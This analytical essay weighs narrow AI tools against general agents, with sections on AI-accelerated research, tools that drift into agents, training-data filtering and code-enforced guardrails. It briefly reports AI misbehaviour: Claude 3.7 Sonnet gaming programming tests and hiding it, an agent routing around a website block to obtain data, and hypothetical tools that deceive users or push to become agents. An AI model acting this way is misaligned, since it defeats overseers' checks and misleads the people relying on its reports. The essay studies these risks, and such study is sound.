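A tool can also do large-scale harm without an attacker. Programs that look unrelated can share faults, as copies of one program do. In Epoch AI's database, about one in five biological models is adapted from an existing one, and 58 build on a single protein model, ESM-2. A scientist who checks one of these tools against another may get the same error from both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of similar shared failures among agents that use the same underlying model, but notes that evidence from real deployments is limited.

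Impersonation doesn't require a general system either. A program that only copies voices can help a criminal pose as someone's daughter on the phone. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre worries about individual victims and about the combined effect of impersonation on public debate, news and elections. He proposes laws against AI impersonation, liability for developers whose systems produce it, and records that trace a picture or video back to the camera.

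Persuasive systems may be harder to regulate, because their users often choose to keep using them. Aguirre expects feeds to move from selecting content to generating it for each user, with that user's reactions used to make the next item more compelling. AI assistants could replace search engines as the place where companies influence customers. He proposes assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first, as lawyers have towards their clients.

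These harms could affect a great many people, but it's less clear that they amount to a catastrophe. Aguirre doesn't estimate their extent. They could most plausibly contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, because a population that can't agree on what is true would respond badly to a pandemic or a war.

### Tools that speed up AI research

A tool can also contribute to loss of control even if the tool itself is easy to control. Just by suggesting code, designing chips or summarising experiments, it may help researchers build general agents sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them.

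The best evidence on how much AI speeds up this research comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

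At twice the earlier pace, progress that used to take a year takes six months. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so the same progress could take anywhere from about eleven months to about four. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier pace.

Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's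 early-warning threshold.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI largely by themselves, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Most of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, but research includes many tasks without them.

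This is strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but weaker evidence that *narrow* tools can. Anthropic's researchers have access to some of the most capable general agents. METR did not measure what they could have done with only code completion and specialised software, which might have produced a much smaller speed-up.

A policy that allows tools and forbids general agents has to account for tools that speed up the development of those agents. The same coding tool could help one programmer fix a hospital's booking system and another train a more capable agent. Banning the tool would hinder both, so a regulator would have to control what AI companies use it for, or control the training of general agents directly. Faster research would make a ban on general agents easier to break and give inspectors less time to notice, though it would not break the ban by itself.

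### Can existing institutions manage these risks?

Supporters of tools can reply that these are mostly risks of misuse, which societies already know how to handle. A misused tool doesn't resist being switched off, and the person using it needs money and materials and can go to prison. *Keep The Future Human* calls the risks of tools "probably manageable if there is will and coordination", and Axios' summary of the RAND report describes AI-enabled biological weapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

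This argument has considerable merit. Police, DNA suppliers and health services can each interrupt an attack without needing to defeat the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists defences that would help against any outbreak, whether or not AI contributed to it, including cleaner indoor air, drugs that work against many viruses and better disease surveillance.

But "manageable" describes what institutions could do, and their current controls have large gaps. Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents, and found none that sets an enforceable requirement for an AI-generated protein design before someone tries to make it. Their paper came out of a short hackathon and had no independent legal review, so its findings are preliminary. Still, they are consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's brief, which cites a June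 2026 open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening. National rules would also cover only some developers, since the tools in the Global Risk Index come from 76 countries.

The contrast with loss of control is also weaker in the worst case. People may control a design tool from start to finish and still be unable to recall a virus it helped them make. Deterrence and policing have to work before the virus is released, because afterward only medicine and public health remain. The reply also leaves out shared errors and faster AI research, which could contribute to a catastrophe without anyone intending harm.

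Aguirre's stronger point is that more powerful systems would hardly make these risks easier to manage. General agents can operate the same biological tools and write the same scams, so the dangers of tools are no reason to prefer agents. Those dangers do justify considering a tool's subject area before releasing it, and Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers can make public. Wide release of most biological tools probably adds little risk. But restricting general agents would not be enough on its own to address the risk from the 13 Red tools, because eight of them are already fully open.

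## Will tools stay tools once agents are available?

Any policy that relies on narrow tools assumes that people will keep using them when agents are available. Karnofsky expected that they would, with little intervention, because nearly all the software he knew showed its results to a person and waited for a response.

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that description of software in his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without a person approving each action. People notice the programs that request their input because those are the ones they see. Yudkowsky thought engineers include a step for human advice when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that this is usually not the case.

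His examples are all narrow. A car's stability control acts on its own, but it only keeps the car stable. The examples are good evidence that engineers make tools autonomous when they can, but they provide little evidence about whether tools also become general.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and researcher, makes the economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When one step of a process gets faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a program needs 60 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person needs 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check saves a seventh of the time. If a better program needs only one minute, the whole job takes 11 minutes, and dropping the check makes it 11 times faster. As the program gets faster, waiting for the person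 therefore slows the job down by a larger proportion.

Competitors who drop the check gain that advantage. In high-frequency trading, Gwern argues, no firm could stay profitable with many people between the program and the market. Gwern is therefore not surprised that Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost so much money when its software went wrong. Customers also favor agents, because most of them want a result more than advice about how to get it. For example, a driver would often rather be taken to a destination than be given directions.

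Dropping a human check saves time but lets through errors the person would have caught. Suppose a check costs $10 in labor, the program makes a serious error in one job out of 100, and the person catches half of those errors. The check then pays for itself only if an error costs more than $2,000. If the program errs in only one job out of 1,000, that threshold rises to $20,000. On this rough arithmetic, people will drop checks on routine work first and keep them longest where mistakes are very expensive. But a company counts only the errors it has to pay for, so it may drop the check too early if the harm falls on strangers.

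In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, divides decisions in a similar way. He expects competition to lead people to hand fast "tactical" decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, to machines. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader can quickly pick from a short list, or approve a plan in advance that includes instant responses. Drexler expects senior people to keep authority over strategic decisions, since giving it up would bring growing risks for little benefit.

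Formal authority may give people little real control, though. Gwern points to signs that operational pressure was leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions without scrutiny. A leader who chooses from a tool's list of options could likewise accept the first one every time.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own actions can learn more from less data. For example, a researcher might want to find the weakest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 doses of increasing strength, knowing that the strongest works. If the researcher can pick each dose after seeing the last result, they can halve the range every time and need only 10 tests. If they have to choose every test in advance, they need 1,023 to be sure of the answer.

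Gwern finds choices like this at many levels. A network can select which parts of its input get the most computation and how long to keep calculating. During training, a system can select the examples it learns from or adjust its own design. It can also run experiments in the outside world. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool on any problem, because an agent can always choose not to act. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares only performance, so an agent that performs better than a tool could still have much worse accidents.

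Most of these choices also happen inside the developer's own computers. AlphaFold's network gives more weight to some parts of its input than others, which is one of the choices Gwern lists, but it still can't affect anything until a biologist uses the result. Only experiments on the outside world require the kind of access that worries safety researchers. GPT-4 is also evidence against the strongest version of the argument, since it gained most of its wide range of abilities by predicting text that people had written. But Gwern thinks its predecessor, GPT-3, made the danger of a planner emerging inside a tool seem less theoretical, because it could imitate agents convincingly after the same sort of training.

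Drexler's answer is to separate learning from doing. For example, self-driving cars send their experience to a central developer, which trains a better version, tests it and sends it back to the fleet. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and no car has to redesign itself.

Drexler extends this to AI as a whole in a model he calls "comprehensive AI services". One service translates, another designs aircraft, and others build and test new services when people ask for them. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology and chemistry, but its job would still be only to translate the text it is given. Together the services could do everything people want from an AGI, so he sees little reason to build a single agent that keeps improving itself.

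Drexler's forecast has partly come true. Companies sell AI as a service, and they mostly train a model first and release it afterwards, as he described. But he expected developers to get broad ability by combining many specialised components. Companies instead found that one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and a scaffold could then turn it into a general agent.

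Drexler also doesn't predict that people will keep choosing tools over agents. The AI services in his model include agents with limited tasks, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. He thinks someone will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it. His model is better evidence that people could get broad benefits without a single all-purpose agent than that they will choose to.

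### A tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a planning tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Good plans make the most of the best resources, and the tool is one of them because it is clever and already running. So for almost any goal, an excellent plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it, and this plan gets better as the tool gets cleverer. The plan could also be indirect, such as having people consult the tool constantly and always do as it suggests.

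One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Another reader pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is a good objection for narrow tools, because a route finder can only output routes. Armstrong's argument applies only to a tool general enough to consider itself as a possible means to the goal.

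Someone would still have to carry out a planning tool's plan, and Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky explains why this may protect people less than it seems to. The tool has to work out what the user wants, predict what each action would do, find a good plan without trying them all, and explain it. Explaining the plan is harder than it sounds. A chess computer, for example, chooses a move by searching through more positions than anyone could read, so its designers would have to decide what counts as a good explanation.

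If the tool's designers reward predictions that come true, it might tell a patient that an illness is hopeless, and be right because the patient gives up. If they reward good outcomes instead, it might output a falsehood that leads people to act in the desired way. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that the danger lies in the mathematics needed to implement it. He didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

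People can sometimes test a suggestion without understanding it. A laboratory can make a protein and measure its shape, even if nobody can follow the calculation that predicted it. Testing works when a trial takes little time or money and failure does little harm, so it's much less useful for a plan that people can try only once.

Events since then have been simpler than Armstrong's scenario, because companies decided to turn their models into agents without any model having to suggest it. One of Armstrong's readers came closer to what happened by asking how to stop people from adding agency when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

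### Long tasks and goal-directed behaviour

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that agency also comes with competence. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a chapter of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AIs tend to get "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective.

Soares argues that a system working on a task for days will meet obstacles that nobody listed in advance. To finish, it has to notice each obstacle, find a way round it and return to the same target. It then behaves as if it wants the result, whatever is happening inside it. Developers who select for success at long tasks are therefore also selecting for this persistence.

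The target may also not be quite what the developers intended. If Anyone Builds It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it also hid what it had done. If a capable system persistently pursues the wrong target, a person who tries to stop it is another obstacle to reaching that target.

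The first half of this argument has held up well. The general models of the early 2020s were poor at long tasks and showed little persistence, but they have since improved at long tasks and become more persistent. When a government website blocked an OpenAI agent's request for hospital data in 2026, the agent found another way to get it. But the agent was still doing the job it had been given, though by means nobody had approved, so this is weaker evidence for goals that outlast a job or for a lasting effort to resist being switched off.

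If Soares is right, people can't have a system that both completes week-long projects and is as passive as a map. They could divide the project into short steps and choose each one themselves, but then the work would again have to wait for a person at each step.

### Is automation a choice?

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), economist Gabriel Unger and computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that leads to automation. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but argue that researchers put too much effort into AI that replaces people and too little into AI that works with them. They attribute this partly to money and partly to the culture of computer science.

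Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents had learned to output finished programs that no human could read. Programmers would have little to contribute. In reality, agents write source code that programmers can inspect and change, because developers had huge public archives showing how people write software step by step. Law, medicine and many sciences have no such archives. Unger and Narayanan want researchers to record how people do this work and use the records to build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps. They also want agents to respond fast enough for a real exchange with the user.

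The proposal would make agents easier to supervise, but they would still be agents. The same records could also help companies automate the work entirely, and Unger and Narayanan say companies are already collecting them for that purpose. So their argument for augmentation doesn't imply that people will keep using passive tools.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, gives an economic reason to expect collaboration between people and AI to do well. It argues that a system that replaces a person has to be nearly flawless, while one that helps a person doesn't. Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up numbers. A builder with a laser level does better work than one judging by eye, even though the level can't build anything.

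Acemoglu and colleagues want AI to make workers' expertise more valuable, not just keep a person involved. Two of the three AI systems they imagine for aircraft maintenance show the difference. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through each repair. The other suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, and can also set practice cases. Both need a person to do the repair, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable. Of the five kinds of technological change they distinguish, they regard only the creation of new tasks as clearly good for workers. They think markets will underinvest in it because firms see more profit in automation, past choices are hard to reverse, and much of the AI community treats AGI as its highest aim.

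The argument's weak point is its claim that AI is a better collaborator than a replacement because it makes mistakes. If that is the reason, this advantage should shrink as the mistakes become rarer. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this when they write that the core tasks of teachers and health workers are unsuited to full automation "at least at present".

### What happened to human–engine chess teams

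Chess has already been through this change. In "advanced chess", each player may consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. Gwern describes how the human's role shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, the engine took over most of the play, but people still improved the results by choosing among its suggestions, and they didn't have to be grandmasters to do this well.

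From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. People had improved on the engine's moves for roughly a decade, but they now contribute mainly before the game, by preparing openings.

We would expect this from the arithmetic of human review when a tool is nearly always right, and it is strong evidence that augmentation doesn't last automatically.

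But chess is an unusually bad setting for the human partner, because the rules and the aim never change and both partners see the whole board. A nurse may notice something about a patient that isn't in the records, and a client may not know what they want until they see a draft. A few hundred chess games can also show that the person no longer helps, whereas in most jobs that evidence accumulates slowly. An employer could therefore remove people too early or keep them long after they stop contributing.

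People still play chess, and they use engines to train. Human tournaments survived the arrival of stronger machine players because organisers ban engine help during games.

### What people let agents do

Data on how agents are used partly supports both sides. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford examined 177,436 "tools" built for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. In this study, a tool is a function that an agent can call, such as "send email", not a narrow AI system. All of the tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

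Stein used a language model to sort agents' tools into three groups. Perception tools read information, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or the position of a drone. When human experts sorted a sample, they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein also separated narrow-purpose tools from general-purpose ones, which let an agent use something as open-ended as a web browser.

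| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, from registered companies only | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

Action tools made up only 36% of published tools but a much larger share of downloads. The trends toward action tools and general-purpose software are connected, because 94% of general-purpose software downloads were of software that can act. The number of software packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

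Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the packages, and he had to assume that each installation used every tool in the package once. He warns that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software development also accounts for about 90% of the downloads. The study does show that agents have moved from reading towards acting, but it can't show whether people are abandoning narrow tools, because everything in it was built for agents.

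Conversations with chatbots have moved slightly the other way. Anthropic sorts conversations into automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, in which the user and the chatbot work on it together. Its January 2026 report classified 52% of conversations on its chat site in November 2025 as augmentation, up from 47% in the previous report, and 45% as automation, down from 49%. By February, augmentation had reached 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

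These figures leave out much of the work people delegate to AI, since they increasingly delegate it elsewhere. Anthropic's June 2026 report compares its chat products with Claude Code, its coding agent. People who wanted a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of discussion in the chat products but gave Claude Code a single instruction. The AI had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the overall difference in freedom came from people delegating the same kinds of task more fully, and some difference remained when the underlying model was the same.

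The share of work that is automated can therefore fall in chat and still rise overall. Suppose 80% of work takes place in chat and 20% in an agent. If 49% of the chat work and 80% of the agent work is automated, the total is about 55%. If the work later splits evenly between them and chat's automated share falls to 45%, the total rises to about 63%. The figures for the agent are invented, but the example shows why the chat figures are weak evidence that augmentation is prevailing over automation.

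Data on approvals also suggest a move towards more autonomy. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval about twice as often as new users. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic thinks its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It sells the agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

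Many organisations are more careful. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. People also seem to stay involved in valuable work. In Anthropic's chat products, users took about 1.5 times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on those from the worst-paid third. When Anthropic asked users what they hoped for from an AI economy, over half wanted to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs.

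### What the record settles and what rules could change

Since 2012, companies have built general agents once they could, and many customers have given those agents more freedom after gaining experience with them. Yudkowsky and Gwern were right about this direction, and Karnofsky was wrong to expect that most AI would remain tools that wait for a person to decide what to do.

Tools haven't disappeared, though. Biologists still look up protein structures, and people still talk through their work with chatbots. Agents have mainly replaced tools where a job has many steps and the user can easily check the result, as in programming. We also can't tell from the record how good tools would be if researchers had put as much effort into them as into agents, so Unger and Narayanan's claim about neglect remains plausible but untested.

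Regulation could change the balance by changing who pays for mistakes. Suppose the program in the earlier $10 check example makes one serious error in 1,000 jobs, and a person catches half of such errors. If the company pays $1,000 for each error, the check saves it an average of 50 cents a job, which is less than the check costs. If the law makes the company pay $50,000, the check saves an average of $25 a job, which is more than it costs. A rule that binds every competitor also removes the advantage of being the first to drop the check, much as the ban on engines does in chess.

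Governments could also require a person's approval for particular actions, as Stein suggests for large financial transfers and legal registrations. This requirement is easiest to enforce when an agent uses a narrow connection, because software that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose and risk. An agent with a web browser could make the same transfer through an ordinary website. Stein's way of monitoring agents would also stop working if they made their own tools as they needed them. AI systems helped to write 62% of the new packages in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

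Acemoglu and colleagues propose broader policies, including public investment in AI that supports health workers and teachers, a tax code that favours automation less, and legal protection for workers' expertise. After reading the paper, the economist Joshua Gans replied that he still didn't know what "pro-worker AI" was. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions and are too unpredictable for governments to steer. This is a serious objection to choosing technologies by their expected effect on wages, but it has less force against a rule about who must approve a payment, because an inspector can check whether a company follows it.

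Acemoglu doesn't expect governments to manage alone. He said at a discussion of the paper that industry researchers' priorities also have to change, according to The Hamilton Project, which published the paper. Rules affect only the developers and users they reach, and anyone can turn an open-weight model into an agent by putting it in a scaffold. This is one reason some researchers are trying to design systems that resist being turned into agents.

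## Can an AI system be built to stay narrow, or to have no goals?

To keep a system from becoming a general agent, a developer can limit what its model knows, limit what the surrounding software lets the model do, or try to build a model with broad knowledge but no goals. Companies already filter training data and restrict what some of their agents may do. Building a broad model without goals is still a research project. The best-known proposal is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025.

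### Training on one task

The simplest way to get a narrow model is to train it only on its task, as AlphaFold was trained only on protein data. That doesn't work for every skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, showed that a network can fail to learn a narrow task unless it also trains on easier, related ones. This result runs against the hopes of Tegmark, who campaigns for narrow tools.

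Their experiment used an artificial task in which a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Four easy versions each use a different set of four positions, and a hard version uses all 16. The researchers trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of all five versions. Of these, 27 learned the hard version, typically within 200 million examples, even though it made up a fifth of what they saw.

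This is likely because a network that has learned the four easy versions only has to combine their answers to get the hard one. A network trained only on the hard version can't learn it in steps, because if it knows only 15 of the 16 positions, it can do no better than guess.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived". They point out that narrow training works in many fields. Self-driving cars, for example, learn to drive without a broad body of text. But they think the same effect may partly explain why general models are so good at many narrow, valuable jobs. Nobody knows how many real skills resemble the hard version.

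### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A developer can instead train a model broadly but leave out dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

The filter works in two stages. Software first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, such as "pathogen". A small language model then judges whether the flagged document's content is a concern. Running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and threw out every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training text.

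The researchers then tested the models on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. In one of the two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline.

Filtering training data is attractive for open-weight models because its effects survive tampering unusually well. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on text of their own. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles also failed to restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the main alternative, "circuit breaking",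 which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material.

This is good evidence of resistance to small-scale attacks. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a government or a large company could use far more computing power. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

The bigger weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the right summary came with the question. An agent that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what its model never learned. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

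O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the text could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which an agent collects and applies material from dozens of papers that its user couldn't understand. A company that hosts its own model could even benefit from the weakness by connecting a filtered model to a restricted database only when a trusted scientist is using it.

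Throwing out whole documents also wastes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping the closely related subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology.

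The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are much larger than those tested. Rathi and Radford also found that a filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, although other researchers had feared that a model needs knowledge of a subject to recognise what it should refuse. But filtering out medical knowledge also makes a model useless to doctors.

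### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tried filtering on a model in public use, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by early November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed data on cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills.

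Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts and tested both in-house on finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
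| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 did. In biology, by comparison, O'Brien and colleagues reduced some scores to chance level.

There are at least two plausible reasons for the difference. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with extensive further training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. Second, hacking depends more on programming skill than on a body of facts. Someone who can read unfamiliar code and work out why it fails has most of what they need to find and exploit a flaw, and Moonshot deliberately kept the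 model's coding skills. If the second reason matters more, filtering from the start would not have helped much either.

Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says the model is still behind the best closed ones. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model had raised the level of cyber capability that anyone can download. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three simulated networks, where the model matched an Anthropic model from June 2026. It was the first open-weight model to do so, although neither model completed the hardest network.

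### Removing an ability or extracting a specialist

Developers who already have a general model would rather adjust it than train another one. "Unlearning" methods try to stop a model from producing certain knowledge, but so far they mostly seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Rathi and Radford cite a series of studies in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning brought it back. Their own models, trained on filtered data, were about ten times as robust as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

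An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model to recover information it was made to unlearn. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that supposedly deleted information can remain in these scores, where an attacker can read it without looking inside the model. Unlearning may still be useful when a company hosts the model and shows users only the finished text, but it gives little assurance for a model that anyone can download.

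The opposite approach is to keep one skill and discard everything else. If each skill had its own part of the network, a developer could simply delete the other parts. Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two separate groups of odd-or-even tasks. They removed as many artificial neurons as they could while preserving the network's ability on one group. A little retraining often brought back some ability on the other group too, because the two groups shared neurons. How entangled the groups were depended on the random numbers each network started training with.

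An additional training penalty helped by pushing the network to use as few neurons as possible for the skill the developer wants, which clears out the rest. With the penalty, the researchers couldn't recover the unwanted skill from the small networks.

Skills seem harder to isolate in large language models. The researchers tried to reduce Meta's Llama-3.2-1B to a specialist in Python programming. Deleting parts of the model and then retraining it on Python produced a good small model with less data than training one from scratch. This also worked better than distillation, in which a small new model learns to copy a large one's output. But deleting parts at random eventually worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. That suggests the model has no distinct set of "Python" neurons, or at least none that this method can find.

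Michaud and colleagues didn't check whether the resulting Python model had lost its other skills, so although it was smaller and cheaper, they hadn't shown that it was narrow, which is what matters for safety. They also used a simple method to choose what to delete, and better ones may exist.

They end by asking whether a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills or comes from one general method that it applies to everything. The answer could decide how far this approach can go. If the skills are separate, a developer should in principle be able to copy out the ones a job needs. If the model relies on one general method, a specialist as strong as the original may have to contain most of the original.

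### Rules that ordinary software checks

A system can also stay narrow because the software around the model accepts only certain actions, however broad the model's knowledge is. An agent for airline bookings might have functions for looking up a flight, issuing a refund and cancelling a ticket, but no web browser or command line. Limiting the agent to these functions rules out the kind of unneeded access that led to the Medicare breach.

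A list of actions isn't enough if the agent can misuse one that it needs. Companies often put rules against such misuse in the model's written instructions, such as a rule against cancelling a flight that has already departed. The model usually complies, but nothing forces it to. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when programmers put such rules into ordinary code instead, as checks the paper calls "symbolic guardrails".

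When the model requests a cancellation, the code looks up the ticket and confirms that it belongs to this customer and that the flight hasn't left. If any check fails, the code rejects the request and returns an explanation. The model can then try something else. The customer's persuasiveness doesn't affect these checks because the code never reads the conversation.

Hong and colleagues collected the rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They set aside statements that weren't really rules for the agent, which left 126. Code could enforce 93 of these (74%), nearly all with only simple checks. The share ranged from 17 of 18 rules for the in-car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical assistant.

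They then ran agents on the three jobs, with every rule in the written instructions, and counted the runs in which an agent broke a rule that code could have enforced.

| Job | Model | Runs that broke a rule, without the checks | Tasks completed without the checks | Tasks completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
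| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, with a user trying to cause a violation | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks on, no run broke any of these rules, because the code blocks every action that would. This result doesn't show whether any necessary rules were missing. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, which is more informative. The improvement was statistically clear for the car and for medical records but not for airline bookings. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped by giving a second chance to agents that would otherwise have finished with a wrong action.

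The medical test also gives some evidence that narrowness itself reduces violations. The agent broke a rule in 39% of runs when it could send any request to the records system, and in 23% when it had only eight specific functions, before the researchers had added any checks. When the user was trying to cause a violation, the rates were 78% with unrestricted requests and 62% with the eight functions.

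Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5 would probably break fewer rules, since violations in the airline test fell by more than half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But a low average violation rate isn't enough for a company that can't tolerate a single leaked patient database. For that company, a check in code is better than a model that breaks fewer rules.

### Why a fixed task makes rules easier

The airline agent in the study had 16 functions, so a programmer writing rules for it can go through them one at a time and ask what could go wrong with each. A general agent may have only a browser and a command line, but it can do almost anything with them. Ordering a book and emptying a bank account can both consist of clicks on a web page. A rule that allows one and forbids the other has to depend on what the clicks would do, and simple code can't determine that.

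Hong and colleagues found the same pattern when they reviewed 80 tests of agent safety. Five of the 25 tests for agents with a fixed job stated checkable rules for the agent, but none of the 55 tests for general agents did. In most of those, the agent had no stated rules and was supposed to follow common sense, but what counted as common sense varied from test to test. The review covers what researchers have written down so far, so it doesn't prove that rules for general agents are impossible.

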